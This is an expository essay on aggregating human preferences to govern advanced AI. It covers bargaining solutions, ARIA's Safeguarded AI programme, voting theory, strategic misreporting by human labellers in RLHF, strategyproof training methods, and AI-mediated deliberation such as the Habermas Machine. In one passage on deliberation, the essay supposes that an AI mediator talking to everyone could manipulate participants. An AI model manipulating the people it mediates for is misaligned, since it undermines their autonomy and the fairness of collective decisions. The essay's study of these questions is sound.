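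Davidad argues that the bargain could still make AI easier to govern. Governments and companies may be more willing to build a safer system together if they can see how it would leave everyone better off than racing would. He acknowledges that this depends on them believing that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe.

An example with two rivals shows why that belief matters. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to each, losing is worth nothing, and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 60 from racing, and no division of 100 gives both that much. If both also believe that a race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing, each expects only 42 from racing and should accept an equal split of 50 each. The equal split is better for both whenever they put the chance of catastrophe above one in six.

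### Why bargaining can fail

Parties can fail to reach an agreement even when all of them would gain from one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both might lock in their demands before learning that the other has done the same, committing them to a conflict neither wanted.

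DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), divides such a dispute into two phases. In the first, each party may restrict its own later choices to influence the other. In the second, the parties report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. During the first phase, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob will eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree. She might also refuse to learn about Bob's commitments for a while, so that he has no reason to make aggressive ones. This is dangerous because Bob may do the same. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the parties predict each other correctly or that they agree on a bargaining solution.

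A central solver could prevent some of these failures, because stakeholders would submit preferences to it instead of making demands of each other. But they must first agree, without the solver's help, on the formula, the disagreement point and the list of stakeholders. Suppose bloc 1 tells its representatives to reject any arrangement that gives it less than 8, and bloc 3 insists on at least 4. No policy or lottery meets both demands, so all three blocs stay at zero, although Q would give them 7, 6 and 4.

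The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to reduce the damage when bargaining fails with "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how the parties bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the parties could agree to simulate a war if talks fail and to honour the result. Suppose a real war would destroy half of a resource, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects a quarter of the original resource from a real war and half from a simulated one. The two sides don't have to agree on what would be fair, and neither has to reduce its demands.

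Surrogate goals work in a similar way. The man who cares about animals and faces a threat to mistreat them could bargain through an AI that cared slightly more about something harmless, such as whether anybody burned a certain pile of paper. People would then threaten to burn the paper instead. The AI would make the same concessions as before, but no animals would suffer if somebody carried out the threat.

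The main difficulty is that people may take more risks once failure becomes less harmful. Someone who would have demanded 50% when failure meant war might demand 60% if it meant only a simulation, so the other side may refuse to take part without proof that the demands haven't increased. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that early AIs or their developers could rule them out by making hasty commitments. It has not settled exactly when each party would have a reason to agree to such improvements.

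### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Davidad got the chance to develop his plan at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. His £59 million programme there, Safeguarded AI, aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AIs against a formal model and a safety specification. Its first uses would be in particular areas such as energy grids and transport, a much smaller task than governing the world. Heitzig (2024) announced the programme's first outline in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, a January 2024 message to researchers, and told them that it explicitly included social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences.

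The programme still needed a way to decide what counted as safe enough. In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited proposals for TA1.4, the part of the programme on how the technology should fit into society. Its questions included which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance for risk, and how to find the Pareto-optimal policy that a bargaining solution would select without too many rounds of computation. This search is close to the job of davidad's solver. ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months, but the money also had to cover work on public deliberation, the governance of AI companies and the distribution of economic benefits. It planned another £1 million for a later phase on the effects on society.

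ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists six funded teams. Markus Brill leads the one closest to the bargaining problem, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), which Heitzig joined. The other teams work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop AI, AI safety checks that preserve privacy, and specifications produced through public deliberation.

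The wider programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities it needed. ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding and expanded its work on tools for mathematical proof and checking.

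Nora Ammann, now the programme director, gives the sum as £18 million in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised programme thesis from May 2026. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Davidad's 2023 roadmap had depended on such cooperation, with commitments from the major AI companies by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

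Ammann still lists bargaining solutions among the open problems, and adds cases where the system has only partial or uncertain information about what people want. She hopes the resulting specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This brings back a modest form of extrapolation, but applies it to decisions such as how much risk a power grid may take.

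### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built the full bargaining solver that davidad described. The closest thing is his two-party code, which searches for the largest Nash product. To extend it to more parties, Turan and colleagues outlined a program that would first list the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative sample of them, and then find the probabilities for those decisions that give the largest product. This takes only a few lines of algebra for three blocs and three policies, but it would be far harder with billions of people and policies that cover every situation an AI might meet. About two years after davidad's proposal, a reviewer commenting beneath Kolly and Segerie's essay complained of a "complete lack" of prototypes for the wider plan, including a simple video-game version that its supporters had suggested.

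*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) addresses part of the problem, which is how to choose one policy for people who would each reward an AI for different things. There are too many possible policies for anyone to rank one by one, so the paper treats them as points in a geometric space and uses volumes in that space in place of rankings. This lets it apply voting methods to the choice of a policy.

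ASPAI's work has led to a method for ruling out policies. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, and leave the final choice among them for later. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which are acceptable. Society should withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately harms a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

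To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues recommend a rule called the approval-weighted veto core. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the group's size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, is greater than the fraction of options that are not better for every member. A smaller group can therefore block an option if its members agree that many other options are better.

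Suppose each bloc accepts any policy it prefers to the status quo. Blocs 1 and 2 then accept P, and bloc 3 rejects it. For bloc 3, P is the worst of the three policies, so only one third of the policies are no better than P. Bloc 3 is half as large as the other two blocs combined, and it can block P because one half is greater than one third. Q and R receive consent because every bloc accepts them.

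If the status quo is added to the list, two of the four options are no better than P for bloc 3. The fraction is then one half, so bloc 3, the minority, can no longer block P, even though nobody wants the added option. Dong and colleagues' third reason for withholding consent fixes this case. When there are options that everyone accepts, the combined rule removes all the others, including P. The fix works only if at least one such option exists.

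They tested these rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 175 of these cases, everyone accepted at least one answer. In 50 of the 319 cases, a simple majority rule approved at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with less than a proportional share of vetoes. It did the same in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a kidney. The approval-weighted veto core never did so in the five datasets.

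This is good evidence that the rule protects minorities better than a majority threshold does, and more than half of the ethical questions had an answer that nobody rejected. Still, accepting a chatbot's answer commits a person to much less than accepting a policy for the whole world. A rule that returns both Q and R also doesn't settle the dispute between the blocs, which a bargaining solver is supposed to do. Like davidad's solver, the rule needs people to report their preferences truthfully, and Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules would work if people didn't.

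## Strategic misreporting in systems that learn from people, from 2023

Most of these rules depend on finding out what people want, and people who expect to lose have a reason to misstate it. If the AI adds up utilities as they stand, it picks P and bloc 3 gets nothing. If bloc 3 multiplies its numbers by five, the totals become 19 for P, 33 for Q and 35 for R, so the AI picks R, which has a true utility of 5 for bloc 3. If the other blocs also multiply their numbers by five, P wins again, and nothing stops any bloc from exaggerating more.

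This kind of exaggeration has no effect under Nash's bargaining formula or under a sum that puts every bloc on the same 0-to-1 scale. But bloc 3 can still lie about how Q compares with R.

| Rule | Result if bloc 3 is honest | Bloc 3's false report for P, Q, R | Result of the lie | Real value to bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities as they stand | P | 0, 20, 25 | R | rises from 0 to 5 |
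| Sum of 0-to-1 utilities | Q | 0, 2, 5 | R | rises from 4 to 5 |
| Nash, no lotteries | Q | 0, 2, 5 | R | rises from 4 to 5 |
| Nash, lotteries allowed | Q | 0, 2, 5 | 30% P, 70% R | falls from 4 to 3.5 |
| Nash, lotteries allowed | Q | 0, 3.4, 5 | 94% Q, 6% R | rises from 4 to 4.06 |

The lie in the fourth row backfires because it makes Q look no better for any bloc than a lottery between P and R. On the reported numbers, a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R gives the blocs 8, 7.4 and 2, while Q gives them 7, 6 and 2. The formula therefore drops Q, which was protecting bloc 3, and mixes P with R. A smaller lie can still help bloc 3, but it would need to know the other blocs' utilities quite precisely. Reporting 3.4 for Q gains it 0.06 points, while reporting 3.2 loses it about half a point.

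### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that almost every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem covers rules that meet three conditions.

- The rule picks exactly one option and doesn't use chance.
- It accepts any ranking of the options from each voter.
- At least three options can win, each for some combination of rankings.

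If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favorite among the options that can win always wins, whatever everyone else reports. Majority voting avoids this problem when there are only two options, because a lie can only help the option you like less.

The proof first uses strategy-proofness to show that if x wins and one voter then changes their ranking without moving x below any option they had ranked under it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If the voter originally preferred y to x, they would have gained by submitting the new ranking in the first place. If they originally preferred x to y, they still do under the new ranking, so they would gain by submitting the old one. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases. It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first, because it wins for some combination of rankings and moving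 it up can't make it lose.

If everyone ranks a first and b last, a wins. If voters then move b to the top of their rankings one at a time, b wins once everyone has moved it, so a single voter's change must have switched the winner from a to b. By moving a third option around in the other rankings and applying the same requirement each time, we can show that this voter gets a whenever they rank it first. Every option has such a voter. It must be the same voter for every option, because two such voters could rank different options first, and both options would have to win.

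Asking for utilities instead of rankings does not help. If two reports rank the options in the same order but lead to different winners, people with either set of utilities prefer the same winner, so anyone whose honest report leads to the worse winner would send the other report. A strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance must therefore ignore everything except the order. In the kindergarten example, it could not take into account that the fifth child would die.

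### Four escapes and their costs

Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises his result that such a rule is strategy-proof only if it randomly mixes dictatorships and rules that always choose between the same two options. The best-known example is the random dictator lottery, where nobody gains by lying because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they get their favourite option.

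However, the lottery ignores compromises. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite policy worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another policy is worth 0.99 to everybody. A random dictator always picks somebody's favourite, for a total value of 1, while the compromise would give 99. For the three blocs, the lottery never picks Q. It also gives cruel people the bargaining power that Cederborg objected to.

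Another escape is to restrict what people may want. Suppose the only question is how high to build a dam, and everyone has an ideal height and prefers heights closer to it, which economists call single-peaked preferences. If three people want 0, 10 and 40 metres, a rule that picks the median chooses 10. The person who wants 40 gains nothing by asking for 100, since the median stays at 10, and asking for less than 10 would lower it. If the rule took the average instead, this person could ask for 110 metres and get 40.

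The three blocs happen to have single-peaked preferences if we order the policies P, Q, R. Two of the three favourites are P, so the median is P, and bloc 3 gets nothing. The median depends only on which side of it each person is on, so it protects a minority no better than a majority vote does.

The method is also hard to extend beyond one question. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes "voting by committees", which settles each issue separately. This is strategy-proof if people's views on one issue don't depend on the others, but it generally isn't Pareto-efficient. Suppose three towns each want a different project, which is worth 3 to the town that wants it and −1 to each of the other two. Each project loses by two votes to one, so nothing is built and all three towns get zero. If they built all three projects, each town would get 3 − 1 − 1 =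 1. A sovereign AI that decided every issue separately would miss all such trades.

Payments work better in theory. In the mechanism named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG), each participant pays for what their report costs the others. Suppose the blocs' utilities are amounts of money. If everyone is honest, P wins, blocs 1 and 2 pay 1 each, and bloc 3 pays nothing. If bloc 3 multiplies its reported utilities by five, R wins and the other two blocs get 10 between them instead of 19. Bloc 3 then pays 9 for a policy worth only 5 to it, so it is better off telling the truth.

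But money means less to rich people than to poor ones, so a rule that measures stakes in money gives the rich more influence. The blocs also can't share out the payments afterwards, because a bloc that received part of what the others paid would have a reason to push those payments up. And some people want things they wouldn't give up at any price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes versions of VCG for training language models, and older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. The simplest of these schemes pays two people when their answers match. That gives someone with unusual values a reason to hide them, which is a serious flaw if the aim is to find out what minorities want.

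Finally, designers could choose a rule that people can manipulate only with difficulty. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that for some voting rules, finding a successful lie can take an impractical amount of computation. Manipulating even a simple rule can require coordination. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three common rules pick three different winners. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. Nine of the voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two or three of them falsely rank C last, B wins. If all nine do, their last choice, A, wins.

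This kind of protection would be weakest here, because AI advisers could do the computation and organise the voters. It would also be unequal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that when a rule isn't strategy-proof, people who understand it well gain at the expense of honest and uninformed people. Even when a rule is strategy-proof, the proof that honesty is the best policy helps only if people understand and believe it. The same paper notes that people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport under such rules.

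### How training on human feedback loses intensity

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of these comparisons, people usually but not always choose the answer they prefer. If two answers differ in utility by d, a person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how reliably people's choices follow their preferences.

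When β is low, how often people choose the answer they like less reflects how much they care. Suppose 60% of users assign a utility of 0.3 to answer A and 0 to answer B, while the other 40% assign 0 to A and 1 to B. B has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.18. If β is 1, the first group picks A 57% of the time and the second group picks it 27% of the time. A wins 45% of all comparisons, so training correctly favours B. If β is 10, the first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does. A then wins 57% of comparisons, so training favours the wrong answer. More reliable choices make the result worse here because a weak preference counts almost as much as a strong one.

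With enough comparisons from each person, developers could estimate how much that person cares. But they usually pool the comparisons, and many people may contribute only one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a training method's "distortion". This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the trained model's average utility. They assume unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. For large β, their bounds are:

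| Method | Model free to change | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about β, at most in proportion to β² | grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

The second column matters most in practice, because developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Under that limit, RLHF can have unbounded distortion if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently.

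Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. It is unrelated to Nash's bargaining formula. In Condorcet's cycle, it would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person, but when β is 10 the best achievable average utility may still be five times what Nash learning delivers. For the three blocs, it would pick P, as majority voting does.

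*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee from the whole population to each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. The method gives different answers to users in different groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so almost nothing is lost. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method used one simulated comparison per person, and distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This works for coffee because each group can have a different coffee. It would not help a sovereign AI choose one policy for everyone, although it might help run something like Yampolskiy's separate worlds. The designers also have to list the groups in advance, so a minority they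 overlook gets no guarantee of its own.

Gölz and colleagues, like Halpern and colleagues, find that RLHF matches the Borda rule when the model is free to change. The match is not exact in practice. The Stanford textbook chapter points out that developers who show people too many long or controversial answers change the voting rule without meaning to. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF instead follows the majority on each pair if only one person judges each pair.

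Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since removing those annotators might also remove honest people who find the questions difficult. But the result shows that deciding whose answers to trust can change many verdicts even when nobody lies.

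### Training that resists lies

In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out that a training method that works like the Borda rule gives annotators a reason to misreport, the same reason the Borda rule gives the nine voters who prefer B. In 2025 Kleine Buening and colleagues studied this problem in a setting where several people label pairs of answers. Each person wants the final model to suit their own preferences, while the developer wants the highest average utility. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answer.

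They show with a small example that an existing method, which estimates the weight each person puts on each feature and maximises total utility, can be manipulated. Suppose answers have two features, humour and accuracy. Labeller 1 cares only about humour, and labeller 2 cares only about accuracy. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no accuracy. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeller 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

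In another example, one labeller makes the result almost worthless for all the others, however many there are, by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The others have no reason to report a view on that feature, so nothing offsets the lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k labellers, any method that fully resists lying (a strategy-proof method) can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a situation like the one with 100 favourites and one good compromise.

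To get around this, they assume the AI can adjust each feature independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that person's comparisons (the "MLE", or maximum likelihood estimate).
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the medians that are possible within those margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the true one.

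If the AI estimated everyone's reported weights without error, this would be strategy-proof for the same reason as the vote on the dam. The AI can set each feature separately, so its choice depends only on whether the median weight for that feature is positive or negative. Someone on the losing side cannot change that by exaggerating, and switching sides would only help their opponents. Estimation errors leave a little room to gain by lying. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most a labeller can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain. It also depends on how well those comparisons cover the things the AI might do.

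With k labellers each making n comparisons, the average utility falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times √(d/k) plus a constant times k√(d/n). The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which would be impractical for billions of people. The real loss might be much smaller than this upper limit, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

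The first term is also too optimistic for a divided population. It depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which may not happen. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −3. The median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many people the developer asks. The method would provide the feature even though average utility would be higher without it. The assumption that features are independent is just as doubtful for a government, because an AI can't expand religious schooling, secular schooling and parents' free time independently.

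*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) has a more modest goal. It aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size, and limits how much a group can gain by lying when all the groups lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers models that developers keep updating from user reports, such as drivers' reports on traffic. It finds that existing methods for adjusting people's influence over time mostly assume the reports are honest.

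The most complete successor so far is *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. It also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, but not that the AI can adjust those features independently. It proves that an AI is strategy-proof if it settles each decision by a separate vote that counts only which side people are on. A random dictator is one such rule. Instead of picking a person at random for each question, developers could train a single model whose random answers give everyone the same expected utility as that lottery would.

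A random dictator's results can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible total. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. The paper therefore tests the rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what mattered but differed on how much it mattered. Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, however, some did worse than under a model that chose at random. RLHF and the rule with the highest total also harmed some of them.

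A version of the paper's method can prevent such harm by guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility, though this lowers the average somewhat. The paper doesn't show that this version is strategy-proof, and it may not be, since people could gain protection by claiming that anything they disliked would harm them. Nobody in the four datasets was trying to influence a system that would govern them, so the tests measure what is lost by preventing lying, but not how much people would lie.

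The same paper concludes that RLHF is strategy-proof if people always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match the ones the model will face. This is consistent with the earlier results because the model uses what it learns differently. Here the model reproduces the split in people's votes, so a 60% majority gets its way about 60% of the time, and a false vote only moves the split away from what the voter wants. In the Borda version, the model looks for the answer with the highest score, so a voter can gain by lowering a rival answer's score. Making a model more decisive may therefore make it easier to manipulate.

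### If the AI could read minds

Under CEV, the AI would work from models of people's minds instead of their reports. Bloc 3 could claim that Q was worth only 2, but the AI would see that it was worth 4. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would no longer apply, since it concerns what people choose to report. The AI could also take account of how much people care without rewarding exaggeration, which would be an advantage over any system of voting.

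Mind reading would not settle what to look for in a mind. Stanford's textbook chapter describes a smart pantry that infers someone prefers crisps because they eat them whenever crisps are available, although the person would rather eat something healthier. An AI that could read the person's mind would find both the craving and the regret, and its designers would still have to decide which one counts. If people often make up their opinions when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, there may be no settled opinion to find. Ordinary people also couldn't check the AI's findings, so a dishonest operator could misreport everyone's wishes at once.

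More importantly, people could change the values that the system finds. Suppose the members of bloc 3 raise their children to see Q as a humiliation, so that it is worth only 2 to the children. The children are sincere, so even a mind reader would find no lie. Nash's formula without lotteries will now pick R for them instead of Q. If lotteries are allowed, this upbringing backfires just as the lie did, and the children get 3.5.

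Changing your own values is riskier than lying about them, because a liar who fails still has the same values as before. If bloc 3 really came to value Q at 2 and the AI picked Q anyway, the bloc would get 2 instead of 4. This risk should discourage people from changing their own values, but it is less of a deterrent when someone else, such as a child or a copy, would have to live with the result.

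The result depends on the size of each bloc as well as its values. If every person counts equally and the AI adds up utilities, bloc 3 can move the result from P to Q by doubling its population, and to R by quadrupling it. Digital minds could do this quickly by copying themselves. Making copies share their creator's vote would remove the reward for copying, but someone could still design a single mind to be useful in bargaining, such as one that sincerely wants everybody to suffer unless its maker gets a galaxy. Wei Dai's floor under the bargaining would not help, because the mind would really have that preference.

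The AI could count only the values people had before a certain date. But proposals for such an AI have been public since 2004, so the date would have to be early to exclude the influence of anyone who might have acted on them. An early date would also exclude the new values of people who have honestly changed their minds. Alternatively, the AI could ignore values that somebody instilled for strategic reasons, but it would then have to distinguish a parent who teaches a faith out of conviction from one who does it to gain influence, and many parents would have both motives.

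### How the main proposals compare

Coherent aggregated volition is the most exposed to propaganda, because it starts from what people believe and want now. A successful campaign just before the AI took its measurements would directly change the result. Goertzel's evidence criterion gives some protection against false claims, but not against a campaign that changes how much people care about different things. While the AI still relied on reports, people could also gain by lying to it, because merging by Hamming distance is generally not strategy-proof.

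Extrapolation offers better protection if it works. A manipulator would have to instil a wish that survived more knowledge and longer thought, so most propaganda would fail. But Yudkowsky's rule gives extra weight to strong, consistent wishes. A movement could gain influence by training its members never to doubt, while people who saw both sides would count for less. Anyone who knew how the AI extrapolated people's wishes could also design an upbringing to produce the result they wanted.

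In bargaining, people can gain without lying or changing their values. They can build up what they would have if the talks failed, as bloc 1 did with its computing power, or enter the talks as three parties instead of one. Nash's formula removes the reward for simple exaggeration, a clear improvement on adding up utilities, but it doesn't stop the more skilful lies in the table. An AI that represented each party would probably be good at finding them.

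In deliberation, people can easily lie about what they would accept, and they gain from doing so under Goertzel and Pitt's condition that everyone must accept the blend. Other participants can question claims that seem exaggerated, and they will stop trusting someone who repeatedly says one thing and does another. These checks work in a town but would be weak among billions of strangers. Deliberation is also meant to change people's minds, so the boundary between honest persuasion and manipulation is unclear. An AI mediator that talks to everyone has more opportunity to manipulate people than any participant does.

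## AI-mediated deliberation as a way to govern, from 2023

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AI to help enormous numbers of people work out shared values, but in 2012 no AI could follow such a discussion. Polis avoids this problem by counting votes on short statements, so it doesn't need to interpret the text. Language models can read opinions written in ordinary words, and since 2023 several research groups have used them for AI-mediated deliberation, in which an AI drafts statements from people's opinions and the people criticise and rank the drafts.

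*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model adds to ordinary voting by writing options that nobody has proposed and by predicting how a person would rate them from what that person has already written. In Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, voters could choose only between leaving and staying, so no intermediate option could win, however popular.

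These predictions are a modest kind of extrapolation. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would have to predict what people would want after years of growing up. Here the AI only predicts how a person would react to a paragraph, and that person can then read the paragraph and correct the prediction.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known mediator of this kind, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how groups of about five people use it to discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to one another, and each question takes about 15 minutes.

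1. Each person has five minutes to write down an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
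5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the original statement or the best revision.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), it compares chains of victories by the narrowest victory in each chain. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change which position wins, though it can under the Borda rule. This matters because a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same paragraph.

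An earlier DeepMind system combined predicted ratings instead of rankings. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, one version weighed everybody's preferences equally and another considered only the most dissatisfied person. They object that combining ratings requires comparing how strongly different people feel and might reward exaggeration. Rankings avoid both problems but, like majority voting, they ignore how much is at stake. If the candidate statements simply recommended policies P, Q and R, the statement for P would win, and bloc 3 would have to rely on its critique and on the model producing wording that the other blocs also liked.

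### Tests against human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

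The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements in response to critiques. The machine's more practical advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person takes several minutes.

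The critiques seem to improve the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have liked a statement more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements took them into account. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

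Deliberation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, moving from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching to the majority in one of every five such groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

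Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Mediation therefore seems to increase agreement in a way that reading other people's opinions alone does not. But the mediator may not have to be an AI, because agreement rose similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

### Minorities and the citizens' assembly

To check how the machine handles minority opinions, the researchers used software to place each text on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in determining where the group's statement fell. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36.

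This is a better result for minorities than a majority vote would give, but it concerns only the text of the final paragraph. People's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore get more than its share of the text and still lose supporters.

In April and May 2023, the researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert witnesses that such assemblies usually hear. The groups' views tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions.

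| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three rows, and views on Brexit didn't change. Since every group used the machine, the trial can't show whether people would have changed their minds in the same way with a human mediator. The choice of mediator still matters, because support for two of these positions rose from a minority to a majority.

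### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues use a process that produces a short list of statements, or slate, rather than one statement that everybody can accept. Each statement represents an equal share of the population. With 100 people and five statements, the process matches 20 people to each.

Under their guarantee, called balanced justified representation, the process never returns a slate in which at least 20 people all rate the statement they were given below "excellent" but would all rate some other statement "excellent" or better. The same holds for every other level of rating. Some members of a large group may still get a statement they don't support. If exactly 20 people agree that a statement is excellent, only one of them is guaranteed a statement they rate that highly. In a group of 40, at least 21 are guaranteed one, because the process can't leave out 20 or more.

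The process uses a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement, and to find the statement that would get the highest rating from its 20th most enthusiastic supporter. It adds that statement to the slate, matches it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among those not yet matched.

To prove this, suppose 20 people had a valid complaint, and consider the moment just before the process matched the first of them. All 20 were still waiting, so the process could have chosen the statement they agree is excellent. Whatever statement it chose must therefore have been at least excellent for all 20 people it matched, including the first complainant. That person then has no valid complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

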